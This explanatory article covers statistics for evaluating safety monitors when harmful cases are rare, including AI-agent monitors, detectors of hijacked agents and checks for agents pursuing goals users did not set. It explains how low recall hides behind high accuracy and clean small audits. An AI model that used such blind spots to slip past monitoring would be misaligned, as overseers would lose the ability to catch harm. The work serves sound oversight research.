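# Evaluating classifiers and safety monitors when positive cases are rare and labels are selectively observed

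## What does it mean to measure a monitor when harmful cases are rare?

A safety monitor is a classifier that goes through a stream of cases and flags the few that look harmful. The cases may be emails, patients, chatbot conversations, or transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a file system. Operators rely on monitors when there are too many cases for people to review. Many newer monitors are themselves language models. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for such monitors, describes prompting a language model to judge another model's work as the most widely adopted approach.

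An operator wants to know how much harm gets past the monitor. This requires comparing the monitor's flags with true labels, which are hard to get because harmful cases are rare, people mostly review flagged or reported cases, and reviewers make mistakes. Medical screening and computer intrusion detection faced the same problem long before AI agents existed.

### The confusion matrix

A case is positive if it is the kind the monitor should catch, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and negative otherwise. Most monitors give each case a score and flag the cases whose score reaches a threshold. Sorting cases by whether they are positive and whether they are flagged gives four counts, which form the confusion matrix.

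The running example is a monitor that reads 1,000,000 agent transcripts, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 2,000 transcripts, including 80 of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 997,980 | 998,000 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers read all 2,000 flagged transcripts and none of the rest, so the evaluator knows only the top row of the table. Readers of this example can see the 20 in the row below, but the evaluator cannot.

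The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | positives ÷ all cases | 0.01% |
| Recall | flagged positives ÷ all positives | 80% |
| Miss rate | unflagged positives ÷ all positives | 20% |
| False positive rate | flagged negatives ÷ all negatives | 0.19% |
| Precision | flagged positives ÷ all flagged cases | 4% |
| Missed share of traffic | unflagged positives ÷ all cases | 0.002% |
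| Accuracy | correctly sorted cases ÷ all cases | 99.8% |

Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, and the miss rate is also called the false negative rate. Recall and the miss rate are computed over positives only, and the false positive rate over negatives only, so none of them changes when only the share of harmful cases in the stream changes. Precision, accuracy and the missed share of traffic do change, because their denominators include both positives and negatives.

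All of these measures depend on what counts as one case. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small computer installation that each day writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Suppose a detector flags one of the ten records from each intrusion. Its recall is 10% if the unit is the record and 100% if the unit is the intrusion. In the running example, the unit is the whole transcript.

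### Why precision falls with prevalence

Precision follows from prevalence, recall and the false positive rate by Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that is harmless and flagged. In the example, the numerator is 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.00008 and the added term is 0.9999 × 0.00192 ≈ 0.00192, so the ratio is 4%. The calculation is shorter in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is about 417 here. A flag is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so it raises them only to about 1 to 24.

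The same monitor's precision would change with the prevalence of harmful transcripts. It would be 99.8% if half of all transcripts were harmful, 81% at a prevalence of 1%, 29% at 0.1%, and 0.4% at one in 100,000. To reach 50% precision at the example's prevalence without losing recall, the monitor would have to falsely flag no more than one in 12,500 harmless transcripts, compared with roughly one in 520 now.

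People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it. For his computer installation, with 20 intrusive records in a million, he calculated that a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Lowering recall to 70% reduced precision only to 58%. Precision, the one measure an evaluator can calculate from the reviewed flags, therefore depends mostly on the false positive rate and provides almost no information about recall.

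Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms once half of them were false. He drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. An organisation that pays reviewers to read 2,000 transcripts may still consider the money well spent if they find 80 harmful ones, or 4%.

Test sets for AI monitors seldom resemble the streams the monitors will work on. Exactly half of the 3,010 cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are misbehaviour, because Yang and colleagues paired each harmful response with a harmless one to the same task. They report the miss rate and the false positive rate, which is sound because neither depends on the share of harmful cases, as precision would. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for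 compromised or anomalous agents. In the test sets with both positive and negative cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

Their own experiments show how large the correction can be. One simple detector flagged 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of the others. On the test set, where about half the sessions were attacks, those rates imply a precision of about 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, the formula gives a precision of 7.6%, or twelve false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it gives 0.4%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour, applies the same correction and reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. It lacked a rate of bad model behaviour, so it used the rate of malicious user requests instead. The assumed prevalence is 800 times that in the running example.

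The formula applies only if the recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the stream changes. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. A false positive rate is an average over a particular mix of harmless traffic, so an evaluator cannot assume that it will hold for a different mix.

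Very low false positive rates are also difficult to establish on a small test set. A detector based on word frequencies flagged none of the 825 negatives in the same study, and the exact upper bound on its false positive rate was still about 0.4%. In a stream where one case in 10,000 is harmful, a rate of 0.4% would mean a precision below 2%. (The detector's perfect record owed much to templates in the generated data, as its designers themselves point out.)

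### Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve

The example monitor is 99.8% accurate, but a monitor that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 100 transcripts in a million. Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as one error each, and at low prevalence nearly all cases are harmless and easy to classify. Accuracy is already misleading at prevalences well above one in 10,000. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) gives an illustrative check of an email classifier on 5,000 random messages, 246 of them positive. The classifier found 138 of the 246, a recall of 56%, yet its accuracy works out at 97%.

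The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect ranking. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) express the area as one minus an average false positive rate. The average is taken over all positives, using the false positive rate at the threshold where the monitor just catches each one.

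In the running example, the 80 caught transcripts contribute almost nothing to the average, since each can be caught at a false positive rate of at most 0.19%. The area therefore depends mostly on how the 20 missed transcripts score. With exactly the same flags, it can be as high as 0.9996 if they sit just under the threshold, or as low as 0.80 if they score below every harmless transcript. If each missed transcript outscores 95% of the harmless ones, the area is about 0.99, which looks excellent, but the monitor still misses one harmful transcript in five. To catch them all, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the monitor flagged some 50,000 transcripts, 25 times the present workload.

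Real monitors can also have nearly the same area under the curve but very different precision. Abbasi and colleagues ran two models with AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On recorded agent runs, the areas were 0.930 and 0.934. Under the released rule for raising an alert, recall was 90% and 88%, but the false positive rates were 17% and 4%. At a 2% attack rate, precision was therefore 10% with the first model and 32% with the second.

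Many researchers recommend the precision–recall curve instead, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compared five gene-finding tools on 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were positive. The tool with the largest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision–recall area of only 0.054. Another tool had a ROC area of 0.772 but a precision–recall area of 0.106, so the two measures rank these two tools differently. Random ranking would have a precision–recall area of about 0.008, the share of candidates that were positive. Because this baseline depends on prevalence, precision–recall areas from test sets with different shares of positives are not comparable.

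McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule that the area under the precision–recall curve is a better metric than the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare. The precision–recall area gives most weight to errors among the highest-scoring cases. When a miss would do serious harm, they argue, the errors that matter are among lower-scoring cases, and the ROC area is the better guide for choosing between models. This is a fair point about models for which nobody has yet chosen a threshold, but it assumes that the operator can review all the cases a low threshold would flag. A team that can review only 2,000 transcripts in a million needs a threshold with a false positive rate of about 0.2% or less, and the ROC area averages recall over all false positive rates, almost all of which are higher than that. Such a team needs to know the recall and false positive rate at the threshold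 it uses.

### Miss rate and missed share of traffic

The 20 missed transcripts are 20% of the harmful ones and 0.002% of the traffic. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how often the monitor misses a harmful transcript. A reader who sees only the second may think the monitor is nearly perfect.

The missed share of traffic is the miss rate multiplied by prevalence, so it can never exceed prevalence. In the example, even a monitor that was switched off would have a missed share of only 0.01%. Axelsson noticed the corresponding effect in his own setting, where nearly all records are innocent. The probability that a record without an alarm is innocent therefore stays close to 1 whatever the detector's recall. He called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

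In the table below, the evaluator's observations are fixed at 2,000 flagged transcripts, 80 of them harmful, and only the number of missed harmful transcripts varies.

| Harmful transcripts missed | Recall | Missed share of traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 99.81% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.002% | 99.81% |
| 80 | 50% | 0.008% | 99.80% |
| 720 | 10% | 0.072% | 99.74% |

Precision is 4% in every row. A monitor that catches every harmful case and one that catches only 10% of them differ by less than 0.1 percentage points in both accuracy and missed share.

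The missed share is the right quantity for estimating exposure, such as how many harmful transcripts an operator should expect among the next million. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues for reading benchmark scores in a similar way, by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of harmful request by how often users make such requests. A 1% failure rate leads to far more incidents in a common category than in a rare one. But the missed share also depends on how common harmful transcripts are, so a claim about how well a monitor detects harm has to rest on the miss rate. If harmful transcripts became ten times as frequent and the miss rate stayed at 20%, the missed share would rise tenfold without any change in the monitor.

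### What stands between the evaluator and the missing 20

To estimate the miss rate, the evaluator needs some knowledge of the unflagged transcripts, and the available data have three defects.

- Few positives: a small number of harmful cases widens the uncertainty around an estimate, and more data of the same kind would narrow it again.
- Selective review: when reviewers see only flagged cases, the estimate can be wrong in a systematic direction (verification bias), and reviewing more flagged cases does not correct it.
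- Label error: when reviewers misjudge cases, they can shift the estimate too, and a larger batch read by the same reviewers repeats the mistake.

Shang and colleagues used a random sample of 5,000 emails that included 246 positives, and their margin of error on recall was still 6.2 percentage points, more than the 5 points they wanted. A random sample of 5,000 transcripts from the running example would contain only 0.5 harmful transcripts on average.

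## How much can a handful of positive cases show?

Suppose that reviewers make no mistakes and read a random sample of all transcripts, flagged and unflagged alike. The only remaining difficulty is the small number of positives. Recall is the share of positives that are flagged, so only the positives in the sample help estimate it. An evaluator who finds ten harmful transcripts, eight of them flagged, learns the same about recall whether the ten came from 1,000 transcripts or ten million. The larger sample only takes more reading. In the running example, where one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 transcripts to find ten positives and about a million to find 100.

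The standard error of a recall estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true recall, is √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of positives). At a recall of 80%, it is 12.6 percentage points with ten positives and 4 points with 100, so ten times as many positives make the estimate only about three times as precise.

### Intervals around a recall estimate

The simplest 95% interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If a monitor catches eight of ten positive cases, the interval runs from 55% to 105%, even though a catch rate can't exceed 100%. If it catches all ten, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 100%.

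Clopper and Pearson avoided the approximation in 1934 by working directly with the binomial distribution. If a monitor with recall r catches each positive independently of the others, the probability that it catches exactly k out of m is

P(k) = [m! ÷ (k! × (m − k)!)] × r^k × (1 − r)^(m − k)

When a monitor catches eight of ten harmful cases, the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 44%, the recall at which the monitor would have a 2.5% chance of catching eight or more. The upper end is 97%, the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching eight or fewer. The result is therefore compatible with a monitor that misses more than half of all harmful cases and with one that misses 3% of them. For 80 catches out of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%.

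The method guarantees that, over repeated samples, at least 95% of the intervals contain the true recall, whatever that recall is. An interval lies entirely above the true recall only if the monitor happens to catch unusually many positives, which by construction has a probability of at most 2.5%. The probability that an interval lies entirely below the true recall is also at most 2.5%. The guarantee requires the positives to be independent. Ten near-copies of one attack provide much less information about recall than ten unrelated attacks.

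Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary because catches come in whole numbers, so the error probabilities cannot be set to exactly 2.5%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), a study of how to measure document searches, compared the common methods on samples of 20 and averaged their coverage over all possible proportions. The last column below shows its coverage figures.

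| 95% interval | 8 of 10 caught | 80 of 100 caught | Average coverage, samples of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55% to 105% | 72% to 88% | 85.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 44% to 97% | 71% to 87% | 97.7% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 71% to 87% | 95.3% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 50% to 96% | 71% to 87% | 95.1% |

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate value of recall instead of at the observed one, which keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about recall before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then updates the prior with the data. The prior is usually a beta distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* work like *a* catches and *b* misses seen in advance. The Jeffreys prior sets both to one half.

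With 100 positives, the intervals from the last three methods agree to within a percentage point, but with ten they are all too wide to support many conclusions. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are good choices for describing a monitor's recall. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer for claiming that recall is at least some figure, because the other two reach 95% coverage only on average and can fall below it at the monitor's true recall.

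### When no miss turns up

Evaluators often find no misses at all. If misses occur at a rate q, the probability of reviewing n cases without finding one is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is the upper 95% bound:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The bound is a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, with the whole 5% error on the upper side. The upper end of a two-sided interval would be about 3.7 ÷ n.

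Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

A Bayesian analysis of a zero count depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. A uniform prior, which treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives almost the same bound. The Jeffreys prior gives about 1.1%, and priors of the same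 family with smaller parameters give bounds arbitrarily close to zero. Statisticians call all of these priors "noninformative", but their bounds differ widely when the data contain no events.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use priors that reflect what they believe. The old contrast agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they centred the prior on that figure and gave a 95% probability to risks below 0.75%. The upper bound then fell to 0.11%. Their objection to the noninformative priors is fair, because those priors put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which is absurd for a medical product. But the lower bound comes mostly from their own prior, which already gives a probability of almost 90% that the new agent is safer than the old one. The data add little, since none of 167 patients would react 78% of the time even at the old agent's rate.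 An evaluator who reports a Bayesian bound after finding no misses should therefore publish the prior and show how the bound changes under other priors.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious estimate can lead to an incautious conclusion when someone uses it in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives, for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. With the rule-of-three upper bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. With their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%. Similarly, an evaluator who calculates a monitor's precision from an upper bound on its false positive rate gets a pessimistic figure, and reviewers who rely on it may take flags less seriously than they should.

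### Random audits of the unflagged transcripts

In the running example, reviewers have already read all 2,000 flagged transcripts and found 80 harmful ones, so an audit can concentrate on the 998,000 unflagged transcripts. The evaluator puts an upper bound on the rate of harmful transcripts among them and multiplies it by 998,000 to get the largest plausible number of misses. The lowest plausible recall is then 80 divided by the sum of 80 and that number.

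| Audit result | Estimated misses | Misses still plausible at 95% confidence | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miss in 5,000 | 0 | about 600 | 12% |
| No miss in 49,900 | 0 | about 60 | 57% |
| One miss in 49,900 | 20 | about 95 | 46% |

The first two rows use the rule of three. When the audit finds one miss, the bound is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of finding at most one, which is about 4.74 ÷ n. An audit of 49,900 transcripts covers 5% of the unflagged ones, so each transcript read represents 20, and one miss gives an estimate of 20 misses. That happens to be the true number in the example, but the evaluator can still claim only 46%.

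The clean audit of 5,000 provides almost no evidence about recall. If the 998,000 included 20 harmful transcripts, reviewers would find none of them about 90% of the time, and the point estimate of recall would then be 100%. Webber points out that such estimates give people who evaluate their own work an incentive to draw small samples, which are less likely to include a miss. Reporting a lower bound removes that incentive, because a smaller sample lowers the bound.

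Even the larger audit would find no misses 36% of the time and exactly one 38% of the time, and reviewers would have to read about 25 times as many transcripts as the monitor flagged. To show a recall of at least 90%, they would have to read roughly 280,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a miss. An evaluator can do better than a simple random audit by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the monitor's threshold.

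### Recall as a ratio of two estimated counts

Reviewers cannot always read every flagged case. Lawyers searching millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit may retrieve hundreds of thousands, and Webber developed his intervals for this situation. His "retrieved" and "unretrieved" documents correspond to flagged and unflagged cases. To estimate recall, the evaluator draws a random sample from each group and multiplies the share of positives in the sample by the size of the group. This gives an estimated number of positives in each group, and the evaluator divides the flagged group's number by the sum of the two.

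Estimating recall from both samples requires weighting each positive by the inverse of its sampling rate. In the running example, reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and found 80 harmful ones. They also audited 49,900 of the unflagged transcripts, or one in 20, and found one harmful transcript. That miss counts as 20, so the estimated recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Pooling the positives without weights would wrongly give 80 out of 81, or 99%.

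Small samples can also bias the ratio upward. Webber describes a search that retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it did not retrieve. The true recall is 25%. With samples of 100 from each group, the estimates average 31%, because drawing unusually few relevant documents from the unretrieved group raises the estimate much more than drawing unusually many lowers it. If the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, the estimate is 100%.

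Webber tested nine 95% confidence intervals for recall in simulations of three kinds of search, with 1,000 searches of each kind and 1,000 samples from each search. The simpler methods did worst on simulations modelled on legal searches, where 0.3% to 11.5% of a large collection was relevant. There, the intervals that treated recall as a simple proportion contained the true value only 70% of the time on average, and intervals based on a normal approximation did so 86% of the time. A standard repair for a single proportion is to add imaginary positives and negatives to each sample. This changed the 86% only slightly, to 90% when one of each was added and 83% when two of each were added.

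Five methods averaged 95% coverage in the legal searches. One adapts Koopman's interval for the ratio of two proportions, and the other four are Bayesian. When the samples made up a large part of a small collection, Koopman's interval became too wide and one of the Bayesian intervals too narrow. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that performed well in all three settings. It uses the same prior as the Jeffreys interval, but accounts for the collection being finite and partly reviewed already. The method draws 40,000 pairs of plausible counts, one for the retrieved group and one for the unretrieved, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

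The choice of method for calculating an interval matters. Webber recalculated the results of the 2009 Legal Track at TREC, a regular competition between search systems. For one system with an estimated recall of 87%, the normal approximation gave an interval of 83% to 90%, while his recommended method gave 62% to 88%. For another system, the normal approximation gave an upper limit of 107%.

Webber's recommendation carries over to safety monitors with two reservations. First, the lowest prevalence in his legal simulations was 30 times that of the running example, and the prior matters more when positives are rarer. If a review of 5,000 unflagged transcripts finds no misses, the half-and-half prior gives a 95% lower bound on recall of about 17%, compared with 12% from the exact calculation, and the difference comes entirely from the prior. Second, he designed his intervals to be two-sided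 and to have the right coverage on average, whereas a safety claim usually needs a one-sided bound with guaranteed minimum coverage. He notes that one-sided bounds are harder to get right and that guaranteeing minimum coverage requires an exact method.

### A random sample of mental-health conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to offer crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when a user is at risk, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with such resources. The researchers counted a failure when a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither safeguard gave the user crisis resources.

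An AI judge, a language model that labels cases in place of a human reviewer, screened all 20,000 conversations and flagged 800. The classifier had already detected 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, which left three failures, or 0.38% of the 800. This count excludes any failures in conversations that the judge did not flag.

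The researchers therefore drew 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000 and had clinicians review them without seeing the judge's or classifier's output. Six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, on the failure rate across all conversations.

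This is a bound on failures as a share of all conversations, according to the paper's methods section. In the discussion section, it becomes a bound "among unflagged conversations", which has a different denominator. The judge flagged only 11 of the 600 conversations, so the change is small, from 3 ÷ 600 = 0.50% to 3 ÷ 589 = 0.51%. The difference is much larger when the denominator includes only the conversations in which a user was at risk.

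| Result | Denominator | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 800 | conversations flagged by the AI judge | 0.38% observed |
| 0 failures in 600 | all conversations | at most 0.5% |
| 0 failures in 6 | conversations with a user at risk | at most 39% |

Only the last row is a miss rate. The second row bounds missed cases as a share of all traffic. Users were at risk in about 1% of the sampled conversations, so a system that missed half of those conversations would still meet that bound. The 39% is a one-sided bound, while Stamatis and colleagues report a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval of 54.1% to 100% for the recall of the judge, which also caught all six cases. They acknowledge that their 0.5% is an upper bound at the prevalence they observed, not an estimate of recall in the population.

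They also use the judge's recall to estimate the total number of failures in the 20,000 conversations. Dividing the three known failures by 100% and by 54.1% gives a range of 3 to about 5.5. This calculation assumes that the judge detects failed conversations as readily as those the chatbot handled well. The six positives in the random sample cannot test that assumption, because the chatbot handled all of them well. The judge and the chatbot are both language models, and both might miss a user who describes self-harm indirectly. The bound from the random sample does not depend on that assumption, but it is much looser, at 100 failures (0.5% of 20,000 conversations).

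### How many positives a strong claim needs

Evaluators can also use the rule of three to plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below q, the monitor must catch all n representative positives, where n is large enough that (1 − q)^n is at most 0.05. If the evaluator allows one miss, the required n rises by more than half. The last column gives the number of transcripts reviewers would have to read, at the running example's prevalence, to find enough positives for a test that allows no misses.

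| Miss rate to rule out | Positives needed, no miss | Positives needed, one miss | Transcripts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 290,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | 30 million |

A monitor's true miss rate also has to be well below the claimed 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the standard, but it would catch 299 positives in a row only 22% of the time. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time.

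The same arithmetic applies to software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, where the tolerated failure rate can be as low as one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years of continuous testing on 10,000 copies. They also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates as a way to avoid this testing. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and establishing that would take as much testing as the original claim.

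In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion. Someone with no strong prior opinion who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, under a uniform prior, a monitor that has caught 299 out of 299 positives has a 50% chance of catching all of the next 299.

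One reply is that evaluators usually know something about a monitor before they test it. They may have tested an earlier version, or know how it works and where similar monitors fail. A prior lets them formally combine this knowledge with new test results. Winkler and colleagues used a prior to reach a bound of 0.11% on the contrast agent's reaction rate from 167 patients without a reaction. Without a prior, the same bound would take about 2,700 such patients. Littlewood and Strigini accepted the principle, but they doubted that anyone could justify a prior strong enough for the most extreme requirements.

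Claims about monitors are much weaker than one failure in a billion hours, so prior evidence could plausibly make up for a small test. Suppose an earlier version caught 200 positives out of 200. If the evaluator counts them in full, 99 new catches without a miss are enough to support a miss rate below 1%. If each old case counts for half, it takes 199, and if the new version is too different for the old results to apply, it takes all 299. The evaluator has to justify the weight by showing how similar the two versions and their traffic are. The new test can't do much to check that weight, because 99 catches out of 99 are compatible on their own with a miss rate of up to 3%.

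## When can bootstrap intervals be trusted?

A Clopper–Pearson interval is for a single proportion estimated from a single random sample. Evaluators often need intervals for more complicated estimates, such as recall calculated from two samples with different sampling rates, or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses simulation instead of a formula. The evaluator draws new samples from the observed one, recalculates the estimate each time, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

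Practitioners like the bootstrap because the same steps work for almost any estimate. In *Bootstrap Methods for Standard Errors, Confidence Intervals, and Other Measures*, Efron and Tibshirani extend it from simple samples to time series, censored data and regression models. In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, DiCiccio and Efron (1996) aim at "routine application even to very complicated problems". Monitoring pipelines are often complicated. A cheap filter may pass some cases to a language model, which passes some to junior reviewers, who pass some to experts, with random sampling at each stage. In *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation*, Terres, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe such a pipeline at Waymo, the driverless-car company. They call the exact variance of its estimates extremely complicated, and simulating the pipeline is much easier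 than deriving that variance.

### From resamples to an interval

The earlier audit of 49,900 unflagged transcripts found one miss, which counts as 20 misses, so the estimated recall is 80%. Bootstrapping this estimate takes four steps.

1. Draw 49,900 transcripts at random from the audit sample, putting each one back before the next draw. Some transcripts turn up several times and others not at all.
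2. Count the harmful transcripts in this resample, multiply by 20, and recalculate recall as 80 ÷ (80 + estimated misses).
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times. Each result is a replicate.
4. Sort the replicates. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval, and the 5th percentile is a one-sided 95% lower bound.

The result is called a percentile interval. The 80 flagged transcripts stay fixed because reviewers read every flagged transcript, so sampling added no uncertainty to that number. Recall therefore depends only on how many copies of the one miss are in the resample.

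| Copies of the miss | Share of resamples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 80% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 50% or less |

The 5th percentile falls in the fourth row, so the bootstrap lower bound is 57%. The exact bound for the same audit is 46%.

### Two refinements of the percentile interval

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses the same replicates but reads them off at different percentiles. In place of the 5th percentile, for example, it uses

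Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) ÷ (1 − a × (z₀ + z)))

Here Φ converts a normal score into a probability, and z is −1.645, the normal score of 5%. The bias correction z₀ is the normal score of the share of replicates below the original estimate, so it is zero if exactly half fall below it. The acceleration a measures skewness, and the evaluator calculates it by leaving out each case in turn and measuring how far the estimate moves. These corrections make coverage much more accurate in large samples. *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (Efron and Narasimhan, 2021) puts the error in coverage at a constant divided by n, compared with a constant divided by √n for the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

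With one miss, the lower BCa bound depends on how the program counts replicates that equal the estimate of 80%. About 26% of the replicates are below 80% and another 37% are exactly 80%. The statistics program MedCalc counts half of these ties as below the estimate, which puts the lower bound at the 0.4th percentile of the replicates, or 50%. A program that counts none of them would, given enough resamples, put the bound at 33%.

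The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, divides each replicate's distance from the original estimate by that replicate's own standard error. The evaluator then uses percentiles of these ratios in place of 1.96. This accounts for uncertainty in the standard error, but every replicate needs a nonzero standard error. In the 37% of resamples without a miss, the estimated standard error is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the lower bound on recall is minus infinity. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) discusses the same problem for averages and mentions setting the ratio to zero when this happens. That makes the interval finite, but the choice of zero is a convention that isn't based on the data.

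### Why the bootstrap fails when misses are rare

If the audit finds no misses, every resample contains only harmless transcripts, so every replicate is 100% and the percentile interval runs from 100% to 100%. The BCa and studentised intervals are undefined because both involve dividing zero by zero. The rule of three gives a lower bound of 57% for the same audit.

About 36% of audits of this size find no miss, so the nominal 95% lower bound holds only 64% of the time. Drawing more resamples does not help, because it only reduces simulation noise. No resample can contain a kind of case that reviewers never found. The bootstrap measures how much the estimate would vary if the sample were the population, so when the sample contains no misses, the estimate is the same in every resample.

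Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured this effect in simulations. When the true recall was 95%, nominal 95% percentile intervals contained it 66% of the time with 20 positives and 38% of the time with ten. A classifier with that recall catches all 20 positives in 36% of samples and all ten in 60%, so samples without a miss account for nearly all the failures. The intervals that failed were usually too optimistic, lying entirely above the true value. BCa intervals did better, but their coverage was still poor with fewer than 50 positives at a recall of 90%, and with fewer than 75 at 95%. Both limits correspond to about four or five expected misses.

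A mathematical result supports the same conclusion. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, calculated the coverage of bootstrap intervals exactly instead of simulating it. For a single proportion, the worst-case coverage of the percentile interval is zero at every sample size and confidence level. Coverage is worst when the true proportion is close to 0% or 100%. As true recall approaches 100%, almost every sample contains no misses, and the interval from such a sample is the single point 100%, just above the true recall. This matters little for proportions near one half, but developers want to make claims about monitors that catch nearly everything, where the interval performs worst.

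The bootstrap's upper limit gets closer to the exact limit as the audit finds more misses. With one miss, the bootstrap's upper 95% limit on the number of misses is 3 times the estimate, and the exact limit is 4.7 times the estimate. With ten misses, the two limits are 1.5 and 1.7 times the estimate.

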